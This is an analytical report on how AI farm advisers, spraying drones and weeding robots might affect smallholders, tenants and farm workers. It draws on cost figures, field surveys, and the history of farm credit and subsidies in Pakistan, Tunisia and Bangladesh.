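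Forecasts carry a similar risk even when the science is good. A forecast that is right 73 percent of the time is wrong in roughly one year out of four. A farmer with savings can follow it every year and come out ahead, but one who borrowed to plant more land may have to sell some land if the forecast is wrong the first year she trusts it.

A mistake by a central AI service can reach a million farmers in a morning, far more than a human adviser could mislead in the few villages he visits. The service's operator can also correct the mistake for all of them at once, if anyone notices in time. *World Development Report 2026* recommends linking the model to trusted sources, having testers try to provoke harmful answers before launch, and having experts check risky answers. These precautions should make errors rarer, but they don't compensate farmers who lose crops to bad advice.

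### Who pays, and who owns the service

Farmers who grew the Green Revolution's publicly funded wheat or rice could save some of the grain and sow it the following year, so they could keep benefiting after the project that supplied the seed had closed. An AI adviser works only as long as somebody pays for the servers, phone lines, forecasts and staff who check its documents.

The cost of advising each farmer has fallen a lot. *World Development Report 2026* puts a year of visits from an adviser at $30 to $35 a farmer, group video screenings at about $3.50 and phone messages at as little as 15 cents. Ama Krushi's cost per farmer fell from 76 cents in 2021 to 37 cents when the state government took it over, because the number of users grew while the budget stayed about the same.

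Conversational AI may not continue this fall in costs. The report forecasts another tenfold drop, but it also gives a figure of less than $1 per interaction, rather than per farmer per year. If each question cost 50 cents, serving a farmer who asked 20 questions a year would cost $10 a year, as much as 50 years of recorded messages at 20 cents a year. Prices for AI models have been falling, so 50 cents may well be too high, but a donor comparing the two services should insist on a cost per farmer per year.

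Farmers will pay for digital advice, but not always enough to cover its cost. In *Try before you buy*, a trial in Nigeria, farmers who had not used a digital advice tool would pay about $1 to $2 a year for tailored advice. Those who had used it for two years would pay 19 to 85 percent more, which was still less than its full cost. In Gujarat, Cole and Fernando found that farmers would pay less than it cost to provide the service during the study, but probably more than it would cost at scale. An expensive service that relied on fees would lose its poorest users first. A cheap message service could perhaps survive on fees, though collecting 20 cents from each farmer might cost more than that.

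Government funding has the better record. Odisha's state government took over Ama Krushi in 2022, when it had 2.7 million users, and has since expanded it to more than 6.9 million. The handover in Ethiopia has not happened yet. The UNCDF project there, which the Gates Foundation supports, gave $1.8 million to public bodies and $490,000 to Lersha, a private platform, and is due to close in December 2026. UNCDF has drawn up a list of priorities for the government and other funders.

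The other likely payer is a company with something to sell. OCP Kenya, part of a fertiliser group, is a partner in an AI adviser's pilot trial, which runs until January 2027, according to J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*. Such a firm can afford to give advice away if the advice sells fertiliser. Farmers could still benefit, since many African smallholders have too little fertiliser. Pethe also points out that Indian farmers already get much of their advice from input dealers, who have the same interest in selling. But if a trial measured only fertiliser use or yields, biased advice would look like a success. If an extra $60 of fertiliser grows an extra $50 of maize, the yield rises and the supplier gains, but the farmer loses $10.

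Farmers also give up information in exchange for these services. Lersha's chief executive says the service collects more than 137 data points on each farmer to help lenders judge them. Kerala's state-run platform, KATHIR, already holds data on more than 3 million farmers. Pooling this information can help the farmers who supply it. When many callers to Ama Krushi reported the same pest, the service sent advice about it to everyone in the area, including the great majority who had never asked a question. A pesticide seller with the same information could raise its prices where an outbreak was starting. This is more a risk than a documented practice, but an overcharged farmer would have no way of knowing why.

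A state can own an advice app's documents, farmer profiles and name while renting its language model from a foreign company. If the company raises its price or withdraws the model, the state has to switch to another and test all the advice again. Wheat breeders did not have this kind of control over farmers who saved seed to replant.

### Adoption compared with the 1960s

Small farms adopted the Green Revolution's seeds later than large ones but in most places caught up by the mid-1970s. Phone advice spreads much faster, because a government can send it to farms of every size on the same day. The MahaVISTAAR app had more than 3 million downloads within a few months.

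Downloading an app is a much weaker form of adoption than planting a new wheat variety, and registration figures don't show how much farmers use a service. In Odisha, nearly every farmer offered the service signed up, but the average user answered 55 percent of the calls in the first season and spent less than half an hour listening. By the second year, 16 percent had stopped using it altogether.

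The lag in AI advice is therefore likely to appear among farmers who already have the app, with those who cannot act on its answers falling behind those who can. They may also find it harder to catch up than small farmers did in the 1970s. Those farmers could see a neighbour's crop and copy it, and cheaper credit and fertiliser helped them pay for it. Advice for a single plot is harder to copy, and farmers still lack the money to act on it in many of the places where donors now pay for apps. In UNCDF's survey, 96 percent of farmers relied entirely on their own savings to finance their farming. More than a quarter said they needed credit, and 6 percent had obtained a loan.

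## Farm robots, drones and the size of farms

A farmer who gets advice on her phone but can't afford the recommended fertiliser is unlikely to buy a robot. Automated machines could still affect her livelihood if her landlord or the farm where she works for wages buys them, or if a contractor offers to weed her plot with them for a fee.

Tractors and threshers mostly replaced muscle. In *Agricultural mechanization and sustainable agrifood system transformation in the Global South*, Daum (2022) distinguishes power-intensive work, such as ploughing, pumping and threshing, from control-intensive work, such as planting, weeding, pest control and picking fruit. Farmers usually mechanise power-intensive work first, because it is the most exhausting and because machines for control-intensive work tend to cost more. With AI, cameras and software can now make some of the decisions that control-intensive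 work requires, so the new machines threaten many of the jobs that tractors left to people.

A weeding robot photographs the row as it moves, software identifies the weeds, and a blade, laser or nozzle destroys them. Picking is harder because the robot must identify ripe fruit, reach past leaves and detach the fruit without bruising it. A driverless tractor follows a satellite-guided route and stops if its sensors detect an obstacle. These machines suit places where labour is expensive and other machines are already common. In 2022 Daum described farming in North America and Europe as fully mechanised and partly automated, with automation growing in parts of Asia and Latin America. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 80 percent of farmers were thought to rely on manual labour.

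Spraying drones suit small farms better. They cost less than a tractor, fly over wet fields without crushing the crop, and let one operator serve many farmers.

### India's drones for women's groups

India's Namo Drone Didi programme began in November 2023. According to a ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government set aside 12.6 billion rupees to supply drones to 15,000 women's self-help groups, which would spray other farmers' fields for a fee. The subsidy covers 80 percent of a drone's price, up to 800,000 rupees. The money comes from the Indian government and fertiliser companies, not a development bank.

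For *Harvesting Benefits of Drone Technology in Agriculture*, Jain, Ashok and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of the women operators and 120 farmers in Uttar Pradesh, mostly by phone. The figures below are averages per acre.

| | Drone | Conventional spraying |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent spraying | 11 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Water | 10 litres | 200 litres |
| Cost of the work | 300 rupees | 437 rupees |
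| Rice yield | 2.04 tonnes | 1.96 tonnes |

The difference in yield was not statistically significant. The 11 minutes also don't include travel, mixing the chemicals, mapping the plot or charging the batteries, so the actual time saved is smaller, especially on small plots.

A farmer who used to hire someone to spray saves 137 rupees an acre. The hired worker loses 437 rupees, and the women's group receives the other 300. The average operator covered 158 acres in the season, so if hired workers used to do all that spraying, they lost about 69,000 rupees in wages. A farmer who used to spray his own field pays 300 rupees to save up to two hours and avoid walking through pesticide, which may well be worth it.

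The operators earned an average of 47,647 rupees in the season. That is almost exactly 158 acres at 300 rupees an acre, so it looks like fee income before costs. A drone with its accessories costs about 1.4 million rupees. At this level of use, the service depends on the subsidy, because even with two such seasons a year, the fees would take nearly 15 years to cover that price, and each pair of batteries lasts for only about 500 acres.

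The area covered varied widely between operators, from 3 to 500 acres. Those above the average were typically less than 3 kilometres from a fertiliser company's support centre, compared with nearly 11 for the rest. They were also more likely to have a relative as their assistant. Feminism in India's *In Madhya Pradesh, 'NaMo Drone Didi' And Their Drone Meet The Limits* (2026) reports that groups often received no generator or vehicle and had to either buy one or accept less work. *From Self-Help Groups to Drone Pilots*, by the government's think tank, NITI Aayog, presents as a success a project in which more than 50 women together earned over 600,000 rupees, or only about 12,000 rupees each.

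The programme is also far behind its target. The government planned to supply 3,090 drones in 2024–25. In February 2026, India's Press Information Bureau reported that women's groups had received 1,094 in total, just over 500 of them under Namo Drone Didi itself. The policy institute IMPRI reports that the government has told the states about the remaining 14,500 drones, which are to follow in phases.

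Fertiliser companies run the programme, and one of them, IFFCO, offers farmers a discount of 100 rupees an acre on its own liquid products. Nearly every operator in the survey sprayed fertiliser. The companies may gain more from selling fertiliser than anyone gains from the spraying fees, which would give them a reason to keep supplying drones that lose money.

### When a robot pays for itself

Suppose a weeding robot costs 6,000 a year, including repairs and interest, and saves 60 per hectare in wages, say 20 days of weeding at 3 a day. The area at which it pays for itself is:

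break-even area = yearly cost ÷ saving per hectare

The robot is profitable to own only on farms larger than 100 hectares. A farmer with one hectare would lose 5,940 a year if she bought it, but would gain 20 if she could hire it for 40.

A contractor who rents out the machine needs more land than a large farmer does, because he collects 40 per hectare, while the farmer saves 60. He has to weed 150 hectares to cover the 6,000. If fuel, an attendant and moving between plots cost another 10 per hectare, he needs 200 hectares, or 200 customers with one hectare each. By comparison, the average Indian drone operator covered about 64 hectares in a season.

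Weeds also have to be removed at the right time. If the contractor has 20 days, he must finish ten small plots a day. He would rather spend the day on one ten-hectare field, so the small farmer may have to wait or pay more. Daum points out that machines are harder to share when the job must be done in a particular week than when it can wait, as milling can.

The farmer's gain of 20 also assumes that she was paying for weeding. If her family did the work and could earn only half the usual wage elsewhere, she would pay 40 for the robot to save labour worth 30. Where the usual wage is only 1.50 a day, hand weeding also costs 30 per hectare, and nobody would hire the robot at 40.

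A subsidy changes which farmers buy the robot. If the government pays 80 percent, the robot costs its owner 1,200 a year and pays for itself above 20 hectares. A farmer with 50 hectares, who would otherwise have kept hiring people to weed, would then buy one and gain 1,800 a year. The public would spend 4,800 a year on it, and the weeders would lose 3,000 a year in wages.

### Family labour against cheap capital

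Whether small farms survive depends only partly on the price of robots. Deininger and Byerlee (2011), in *The Rise of Large Farms in Land Abundant Countries*, explain why families still run most of the world's farms. Relatives share the profit, so they work hard without supervision, while hired workers spread over many fields are expensive to supervise. Families also know their own soil and weather, and they can do other work when the crop doesn't need them.

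Large farms have cheaper capital. A small loan costs a bank nearly as much to arrange as a large one, so banks charge small farmers more or turn them away. Some Argentine farm companies borrowed abroad at half the rate local banks charged. Other things being equal, a small farm can compete as long as:

supervision cost the family avoids > extra cost of the family's capital

AI can affect both the cost of supervising labor and the cost of capital. In the invented example below, a large farm pays 400 per hectare in wages and loses another quarter of that to supervision and careless work. The large farm and a small one each use 500 of capital per hectare, on which the large farm pays 8 percent interest and the small one pays 20 percent.

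| Situation | Supervision cost avoided | Extra cost of capital | Small farm's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Large farm monitors its workers remotely, losing only 10 percent | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Both farms also buy robots, halving wages and doubling capital | 20 | 120 | −100 |
| Small farm hires the robots and needs only 200 of its own capital | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| Small farm also gets a loan at 14 percent through better credit scoring | 20 | 12 | +8 |

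When farms have to buy robots, small farms lose ground to large ones. Robots reduce the need for hired labour, which large farms find harder to supervise, and add equipment to finance, which large farms can do more cheaply. Hiring robots from a contractor nearly restores the balance, provided the contractor can borrow as cheaply as a large farm and passes the saving on. Cheap advice could also help small farms if smallholders can get by phone nearly everything it offers the managers of large farms.

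Well before today's AI, Deininger and Byerlee expected remote monitoring to favour large farms. They argued that satellite guidance makes a tractor driver's skill less important and that images from above can partly replace a family's knowledge of its fields. Companies in Argentina and Ukraine claimed that one good manager could supervise 10,000 to 15,000 hectares of grain or oilseeds. AI could extend such supervision to crops that need many workers, for example with cameras that count the fruit each worker picks or check a row for missed weeds. The companies' claims about grain don't show whether AI has done this on ordinary farms.

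Cheap capital and machinery have often failed to make large farms productive. In Sudan, subsidised loans for machinery attracted businessmen and civil servants to sorghum and sesame farms of more than 1,000 hectares, most of them run by hired managers. The farms encroached on other people's land, which led to serious conflict. Yields stagnated or fell. They were about half a tonne per hectare, compared with four tonnes in similar conditions in Australia. Better sensors would not have made the farms' land rights secure or given their operators a reason to invest in the land.

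### Farm size in India before AI

Family labour's advantage over hired labour in India began to shrink long before AI could be used to monitor fields. Deininger, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Can Labor-Market Imperfections Explain Changes in the Inverse Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, followed farms across the country from 1982 to 2008. Small farms' lead in output per hectare weakened considerably, largely because farmers replaced workers with machines as jobs outside farming drew people away. Family labour was more efficient than hired labour in 1982 and 1999, but not in 2008. If that is still true, remote monitoring has less of an advantage to erode in India than the theory suggests. Monitoring may matter more where hired labour is still much less efficient.

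Chandio and Bevis (2026) used records from more than 5,000 Indian farm households between 1971 and 1999 to trace the U-shaped pattern that Batabyal described, in which middle-sized farms do worst. The pattern emerged gradually as large farms mechanised and hired more labour than middle-sized ones, and it was in place by the turn of the century.

Small farms have not lost their productivity advantage everywhere. The Week's *IIT Bombay researchers find smaller farms more productive than larger ones* (2025) reports on a study of India's drier regions from 1975 to 2014. The study found that the advantage had weakened but not fully reversed, despite extensive mechanisation. A summary from the University of Hyderabad adds that this weakening does not make larger farms inherently more productive.

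*Are There Too Many Farms in the World?* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 2022) gives the most detailed explanation of the U shape. In the 18 Indian villages studied, hiring a man cost a fixed amount of about 178 rupees a day plus 21 rupees an hour, according to the working paper. A four-hour job therefore cost about 66 rupees an hour, and an eight-hour job about 43. Part of the fixed amount probably pays for the worker's journey to the field and for turning down other work.

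The smallest farms avoid this cost because relatives do the work. Large farms can give a hired worker a full day's work. Farms in between often need him for only a few hours, so they pay the high rate or leave the work undone. The larger farms then pull ahead because of their machines. Bigger sprayers cost less for each litre they can spray in an hour, but they are practical only on bigger farms.

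Foster and Rosenzweig estimate that the best farm size for weed and insect control is 24 acres (about ten hectares), at a time when the average Indian farm had just over three acres. In the published version, they calculate that if all Indian farms were large enough to get the most from their land, there would be 82 percent fewer farms and income per farm worker would be 68 percent higher. In the working paper, they calculate that the number of people working on farms would fall by only 16 percent. Most of the families who gave up their farms would therefore still work in agriculture, presumably for somebody else. The averages do not show whether these families would gain, which would depend on whether they still owned the land and how much rent they received.

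In the same results, workers cost more per hour for short jobs, but sprayers of the same capacity did not. If the same holds for robots, middle-sized farms could gain the most from hiring them, because a robot could replace a worker needed for only half a day. Robots also need no driver, which removes one reason for making machines large. If small robots cost no more per hectare than large ones, the best farm size could fall.

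A farm can have a high yield and still provide a poor living. Ayaz and Mughal (2022), in *Farm Size and Productivity*, studied 5,645 farms in Pakistan and found that a farm twice as large had a yield about 5 percent lower. The difference disappeared when they valued family labour at market wages. Some small farms are productive because relatives work for very little, often because they consider it dishonourable to work for another farmer. Automation might free these relatives from poorly rewarded work, but it would raise their income only if they could find better work and were willing to take it.

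### Predictions for workers, tenants and women

The table applies this reasoning and the record of earlier machines to the people automation is most likely to affect. Its entries, particularly those on weeding and picking robots, are forecasts, not measured effects.

| Group | Prediction | What it assumes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired sprayers | They lose most of this work where drone hire is available | Drones stay cheaper than hand spraying when subsidies end | Operators close or charge more than hand sprayers |
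| Hired weeders | They lose more days of work than sprayers do, and women lose most | Weedkiller or robots cost less than local wages | Hired weeding stays steady on farms that switch |
| Fruit and vegetable pickers | They keep their jobs for longer in low-wage countries | Picking robots remain expensive | Farms there buy picking robots without a subsidy |
| Tenants | More landlords take back their land | Landlords had let it because careful work was hard to supervise | Landlords with robots keep as many tenants as similar landlords without them |
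| Small owners | More of them rent land to machine owners than sell it | They trust the rental agreement and can choose between renters | Land sales rise faster in automated districts than in similar ones |
| Women operators | A few earn good money, but women in the village earn less in total | A machine replaces more women's work than it creates | Women's total earnings rise after the machines arrive |

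Spraying an acre by hand takes about two hours, so a labourer who loses spraying work should lose fewer days than one who loses weeding or harvest work. Drones could still take jobs from weeders if they spray weedkiller on fields that were weeded by hand, though not if they only replace knapsack spraying. Almost a third of the women in the Uttar Pradesh survey sprayed weedkiller. Where this replaces hand weeding, a programme meant to employ women would remove work that women commonly do. Hired women lost the most work in the Karnataka voucher trial, which is a reason to check for this early.

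The risks harvest workers face depend on the crop. Combine harvesters can already cut grain without AI, so better software should not make much difference there. Rules can displace cane cutters sooner than robots do. Deininger and Byerlee note that standards against burning cane before harvest practically rule out cutting it by hand and halve the labour required. Pickers on export farms could also lose work to robots in other countries. If robots make it cheap to grow berries or salad near European or American cities, buyers there may import less. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* predicts that AI will shift trade in favour of countries with plenty of capital, which makes this plausible, although the report's argument is not about fruit.

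Tenants have more to fear from weeding robots than from the Green Revolution's seeds, because a robot can do the careful work that Osmani expected to protect them. As with tractors in Pakistan, a subsidy could tip a landlord towards replacing tenants with machines. But a landlord who can hire a robot might instead share the cost with a tenant who does the rest of the work, so the outcome will depend on how much of the season's work the machines can do.

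A few companies can also come to control much of the farming without any change in who owns the land. In Argentina, some companies own no land or machines. They rent fields, hire contractors to work them, and borrow where interest rates are low. By 2009 the 30 largest of these companies controlled about 2.4 million hectares. Landowners had clear titles and could choose among several companies, so many received more in rent than they could have earned by farming. In Russia and Ukraine, where landowners had little bargaining power, rents were very low for the quality of the land.

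AI makes the Argentine arrangement easier to copy because it helps a company manage scattered fields from a distance. Small owners with secure titles could gain while landless families lose the chance to rent, as happened when tractor owners in Indian Punjab rented land from small owners. A customary landholder might also lose if her chief negotiated with the company on her behalf. Land ownership figures might not change, so researchers need to record who farms each plot as well as who owns it.

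### If AI spreads to manual work

*World Development Report 2026* models how many jobs in low- and middle-income countries AI might affect by 2035. It counts a job as exposed if AI could technically take over or assist with enough of its tasks, whether or not the worker is expected to lose it.

In the moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year, and exposure reaches 25 percent of employment by 2035. The advanced scenario assumes breakthroughs that let AI do routine manual work. The rate rises to 10 percent a year, and more than half of employment becomes exposed, including many jobs in farming and manufacturing.

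The World Bank considers the moderate scenario more likely. But the two rates are assumptions, not estimates from robot trials, and other AI abilities have advanced quickly enough that planning only for the moderate scenario would be unwise. The advanced scenario would let machines do control-intensive farm work in many more places, though it would not make those machines cheap.

The report also argues that the speed of adoption will matter more than technical progress. Its adoption scenarios start from the share of people who use ChatGPT, which anyone with a suitable phone and an internet connection can try. A weeding robot will probably spread more slowly because it needs a buyer, a mechanic, a way to reach the field and enough paying customers. India's government heavily publicised its drone programme but distributed only a small fraction of the drones it had planned.

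For a farm that hires its weeders, the wage at which a robot becomes the cheaper choice is:

break-even wage = hire price per hectare ÷ days of hand weeding per hectare

In the earlier example, the robot costs 40 to hire and replaces 20 days of weeding, so the break-even wage is 2 a day. If better robots cut the hire price to 20, the break-even wage falls to 1 a day, and weeders in much poorer districts would be competing with the machine. A subsidy that halves the hire price has the same effect on them, and a lender can calculate that effect before approving the loan.

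## Loans and subsidies that changed who gained

IDA's tractor credits of the late 1960s excluded Pakistani farmers with less than 75 acres. About a decade later, other lenders began sending money through the same state bank, the Agricultural Development Bank of Pakistan, but excluded farmers with more than a certain amount of land. The bank still financed tractors, so the later loans are a useful test of how much an eligibility rule alone can change.

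### A ceiling on the borrower's land

The first of these, IFAD's Small Farmers Credit Project, was meant for small farmers, tenants and landless labourers. Loan officers travelled to remote villages and offered credit for irrigation, land improvement and equipment. According to IFAD, more than 80 percent of participants reported higher yields, livestock output and incomes, and over two-thirds raised their incomes by 90 percent. Borrowers reported these gains themselves, and their results were not compared with those of similar farmers who did not borrow. IFAD's account also does not break down the money by farm size.

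IFAD's *Small Farmers’ Credit Project II* set a high land limit, accepting anyone with less than 25 acres (ten hectares) of irrigated land. In a 1996 survey of rural Pakistan, only about 4 percent of households farmed more than 25 acres, so a limit at that level excluded almost no one but the biggest farmers. IFAD's *Smallholder and Women’s Rural Credit Project* credits an earlier limit of 12.5 hectares with reaching the poorest rural families. That claim is hard to believe, and IFAD's *Pakistan Country Portfolio Evaluation* describes serious shortcomings in reaching the landless and people without assets. It also found that baseline surveys were often inadequate or late, which made the benefits hard to measure. Even a very low limit would have missed most of the rural poor, because 57 percent of them lived in households that did not depend on farming, according to IFAD's *Islamic Republic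 of Pakistan Country programme evaluation*.

*Agricultural Credit Program* (2002), an evaluation by Japan's aid agency, JICA, shows what small farmers borrowed for over a three-year period. Japan financed part of this borrowing by lending the bank 10 billion yen between 1992 and 1995, with a stricter land limit, usually 5.1 irrigated hectares.

| Purpose | Share of loans | Share of money | Average loan (rupees) |
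|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors | 11% | 43% | 325,000 |
| Other farm implements | 4% | 6% | 123,000 |
| Irrigation | 7% | 7% | 81,000 |
| Other farm improvements, often dairy | 78% | 44% | 45,000 |

Most borrowers took small loans, but about one in nine bought a tractor, and those borrowers received nearly half the money. In January 1992, for political reasons, the government had encouraged tractor purchases by cutting the interest rate on tractor loans from 12.5 to 8 percent while leaving the irrigation rate unchanged. It reversed the cut by September 1993.

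Irrigation seems to have been the better use of the money. Among 100 borrowers interviewed in 2001, those who borrowed for irrigation reported net farm income 242 percent higher after the loan than before it, compared with 73 percent higher for those who bought tractors. Consumer prices had nearly doubled in the meantime, and the average small farm in Pakistan had increased its net income by 92 percent in seven years. By that rough standard, the tractor buyers had fallen behind the average small farm. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 20 irrigation borrowers and 24 tractor buyers, but the gap is large.

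Tractor buyers' farms also grew, though much less than in the 1960s, from 15.7 acres to 21.3 in a 1994 survey. JICA does not report who had been farming the extra acres. Rana Sarwar wrote in an independent opinion for the evaluation that the tractors had displaced small farmers and labourers. He also wrote that politicians had taken loans in small farmers' names, and that bribes cost borrowers 5 to 10 percent of the loan. Sarwar had worked with small farmers' organisations for more than three years but gave no count of such cases, so his account is better evidence that these abuses occurred than of how common they were.

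### Which borrowers gained most

*The impact of farm credit in Pakistan* (Khandker and Faruqee, 2003) uses the 1996 survey of 4,380 households to estimate what the bank's loans did for different borrowers. To limit selection bias, Khandker and Faruqee used neighbours' schooling and land to help predict how much each household would borrow, because neighbours compete for the same limited credit. They then related each household's spending to its predicted borrowing. The method fails if educated neighbours also help a household in other ways, such as by passing on advice.

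| Land farmed | Share of households | Share of the bank's loans | Extra yearly consumption per 100 rupees lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12.5 acres, including none | 88% | 42% | 13 rupees |
| 12.5 to 25 acres | 8% | 41% | 0.1 rupees |
| Over 25 acres | 4% | 17% | 0.2 rupees |

The last two effects are too small to distinguish from zero, so the table suggests that the loans relieved poverty only on the smaller farms. Richer households did not necessarily waste the loans, since they may have invested their gains instead of spending them.

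The 17 percent in the table is a better guide to large landowners' share of the money than the 42 percent in the paper's conclusion. The conclusion calls the 42 percent their share of formal finance, but it is their share of the households that borrowed only from formal lenders.

The bank depended on cheap public funds, which amounted to a subsidy of 3.3 billion rupees in 1995. Khandker and Faruqee put the gain in borrowers' consumption at about 2.5 billion, so the lending cost more than it achieved. They then calculated the result if small farmers had received all of it:

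44.2 billion rupees lent × 13 percent = 5.7 billion rupees of extra consumption

If small farmers had used more than twice as much credit just as productively, benefits would have exceeded the subsidy by 73 percent. That assumption is optimistic, but the additional loans would have had to return only 3.5 percent to cover the subsidy, provided that existing loans to small farmers still returned 13 percent and the subsidy stayed the same. Small loans cost more to administer, but small farmers were also more likely to repay. The bank recovered only 45 percent of what borrowers owed it in 1996, and many of the defaulters were large landowners who could afford to pay but had enough political influence to avoid it.

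A low interest rate can attract the wrong borrowers. Pakistan once offered interest-free loans for seed and fertiliser, and large farmers took most of them. IFPRI's *Agricultural production credit* (2016) reports that a charge of 7 percent sharply reduced large farmers' borrowing but did not affect small farmers'. A likely reason is that an interest-free loan is worth taking even for a farmer who doesn't need it, while 7 percent is still cheap for a small farmer whose alternative is a moneylender. The government adopted the charge, which also reduced its spending.

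### Tunisia's state farms

The political scientist Stephen King, writing for MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East, says that after 1986 Tunisia's government broke up state-run cooperatives and handed their land to farmers who already had plenty. These farmers also received cheap inputs, credit and technical help. The World Bank had supported the policy since its first loan for reforming Tunisian agriculture.

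The bank's 1995 report on Tunisia estimated the transfers at nearly a million hectares, "with at best neutral, and probably negative, consequences for the poor". New managers typically began by dismissing many workers, and farming as a whole added no jobs during the reforms. King opposed the policy and had no comparison group, but the bank's admission is more credible because it had an incentive to describe its own programme favourably.

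Since the 1970s, the bank had guidelines against supporting projects that made landholding more unequal. Enforcing them would have protected the poor, but an official told King that the bank chose not to enforce them because the area was relatively small and it hoped to win other arguments with the government. The bank also chose not to enforce such a rule in Morocco, where Keith Griffin saw large farmers buy out their neighbours ahead of an irrigation project.

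### Cheap water and fertiliser in Bangladesh

A government can avoid choosing borrowers by making inputs cheaper for everyone. Bangladesh paid more than half the cost of fertiliser until about the mid-1970s. In the early 1980s it still paid 50 to 80 percent of the cost of low-lift pumps, which draw water from rivers and ponds, and over 90 percent of the cost of deep tubewells. Water from the big canal schemes was almost free.

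Input subsidies reduce how much a farmer needs to borrow. If the fertiliser and water for an acre cost 100, a farmer who can raise only 60 has to leave part of the acre untreated. With a 50 percent subsidy she needs only 50 and can treat all of it. Osmani and Quasem found in field surveys that small farmers in Bangladesh used more fertiliser per acre than large ones and irrigated a larger share of their land, although they received less credit per acre.

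Osmani thinks only the subsidies could have made this possible, but he also reports that more than two-thirds of Bangladesh's formal credit soon passed into informal lending. Some small farmers may therefore have bought their fertiliser with money that a richer neighbour had borrowed from a bank. Subsidies and relending could both have helped, and the surveys can't separate their effects because they had no group of farmers who paid full price.

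This approach is expensive because it pays everyone who buys. In the example above, the farmer with one acre receives 50 from the government, and a neighbour with 20 acres receives 1,000. Critics on the left attacked input subsidies because larger farms receive more, and critics on the right attacked them because they distort prices. Osmani accepts that better credit would have been preferable, but it was not available.

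The size of a subsidy did not reliably predict how widely a technology spread. Deep tubewells, which had the largest subsidy, increased from about 4,500 in 1977 to 33,000 in 2010, while shallow tubewells, which the government sold at cost in the early 1980s, increased from 3,000 to 1.4 million. A deep tubewell waters far more land, so the difference in irrigated land was smaller than the difference in well counts. But a shallow tubewell was cheap enough for one person to buy, and the owner could sell water to neighbours.

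### Pumps that the landless owned

The owner of a village's only pump has some of the power of a landlord. In 1980 Proshika, a Bangladeshi development organisation, began helping groups of landless people and very small farmers buy pumps and sell water to nearby farmers. In *Mobilization of the Rural Poor for Access to Agricultural Resources*, Karim explains how a group started.

1. The group chose an area to irrigate and signed an agreement with the farmers there, usually for five years.
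2. It borrowed the price of the pump without collateral, at first from Grameen Bank and after 1985 from Proshika's own fund, because late loans had ruined some groups' seasons.
3. Proshika trained one member to run the pump and another to look after the channels.
4. At harvest, the farmers generally paid with 25 to 30 percent of the crop.

Because farmers paid in crops, they needed no cash at planting time. The group still had to pay for diesel and repay its loan, so it took on much of the risk of a bad harvest. When the price of diesel and oil rose by half in 1982–83, the groups' results worsened. An early flood the following year damaged the rice so badly that most groups lost money. In ordinary seasons about three-quarters succeeded, both in an outside researcher's 1982 study of 83 projects and among the 251 operating in 1987–88. The groups repaid 75 percent of their Grameen loans, and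 by July 1987 they had repaid 71 percent of what was due to Proshika's fund. Official farm lenders recovered 46 percent that year.

Karim was a deputy director of Proshika, so his judgement that the groups proved the poor creditworthy is not neutral. The repayment record supports him better than the success rate does, because he does not define success. In *The water sellers* (1991), Wood, Palmer Jones and colleagues studied more than 150 of the groups and treated the programme as an attempt at agrarian reform as well as a way to earn money.

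It never became large enough to reform much. By 1988–89 Proshika had 308 irrigation groups, 201 of them with shallow tubewells, when Bangladesh had about 220,000 such wells. BRAC, a bigger organisation, helped groups of 75 to 100 landless shareholders buy tubewells, mainly deep ones. IWMI, a water research institute, counted 309 of these groups in 1991. A field organiser could spend more than a year with a group before it was ready to start a project, and then had to mediate between its members and the landowners.

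Mukherjee reviewed studies of water selling in the region in *Groundwater Markets in the GMB basin* (2004) and found that individuals owned nearly all the pumps, though the landless groups were a notable exception. In one village in *Changes of Groundwater Markets in Bangladesh and West Bengal* (2005), the biggest landowners had 22 of the 30 shallow tubewells. Small farmers there could buy water, but the profit from selling it went mostly to people with land. But HR Wallingford, a British water research company, found that after tubewells became cheaper in the early 1990s, some farmers who had been buying water earned enough from their irrigated crops to buy their own wells.

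### Small engines and the right to import them

Tubewells became cheaper partly because Bangladesh changed its import rules. Until the late 1980s, the government restricted imports of Chinese diesel engines and two-wheel tractors, which it considered inferior. A two-wheel tractor, or power tiller, is a small engine on wheels that a farmer walks behind. According to Gisselquist and Grether's *An Argument for Deregulating the Transfer of Agricultural Technologies to Developing Countries*, one company had the exclusive right to distribute the only Chinese model the government had approved. The company lost business in 1989, when the government let in cheaper models.

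By 1995, importers paid no duty on power tillers and buyers could get credit for them, according to IFPRI's *Liberalize trade in machines* (2021). A cyclone had made the change urgent by killing large numbers of the cattle that pulled ploughs. India kept its tariffs, which, along with other charges, raised the price of an imported tiller from 70,000–80,000 rupees to nearly the 92,000 rupees that a locally made one cost.

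*Rural and Agricultural Mechanization* (Biggs and Justice, 2015) reproduces estimates that Bangladesh had 500 power tillers in 1984, 5,000 in 1989, 100,000 in 1996 and 420,000 in 2011. The number grew by about 58 percent a year from 1984 to 1989 and 53 percent a year from 1989 to 1996, so the estimates don't show that the reform sped up growth. Keeping up that pace from a much larger base probably did require open imports, but the figures don't separate the effect of the new rules from that of losing so many draught animals.

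The evidence from small farms is clearer. Takeshima (2016), in *Agricultural mechanization and south south knowledge exchange*, reports that machines tilled 30 percent of Bangladesh's cultivated area in the mid-1990s and 95 percent in 2015, and that they had spread to farmers who owned an average of half a hectare. Few people with so little land could justify buying a tiller. Mottaleb (2015), in *Uptake of scale appropriate agricultural machinery in Bangladesh*, found that households that owned machines tended to have more assets and to live in areas with more credit, electricity and roads. Households without machines hired them. In north-east Thailand, too, 47 percent of farm households owned a two-wheel tractor by 2003 and 89 percent used one, so roughly two in five relied on somebody else's.

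The reform cost the government little beyond the duties it gave up and the credit it provided. People who had earned money ploughing with bullocks presumably lost work, but none of these studies measures how much.

Governments have also tried to run tractor-hire services themselves. Bangladesh's state farm-supply agency ploughed with its own tractors for a time, with limited success. Many African governments set up tractor stations after independence, and most of these lost money and closed. Drivers earned the same salary whether or not their tractors were working, and the official fee often did not cover repairs. A private owner who has borrowed to buy a machine has a strong reason to keep it working, though he will also neglect distant and awkward plots.

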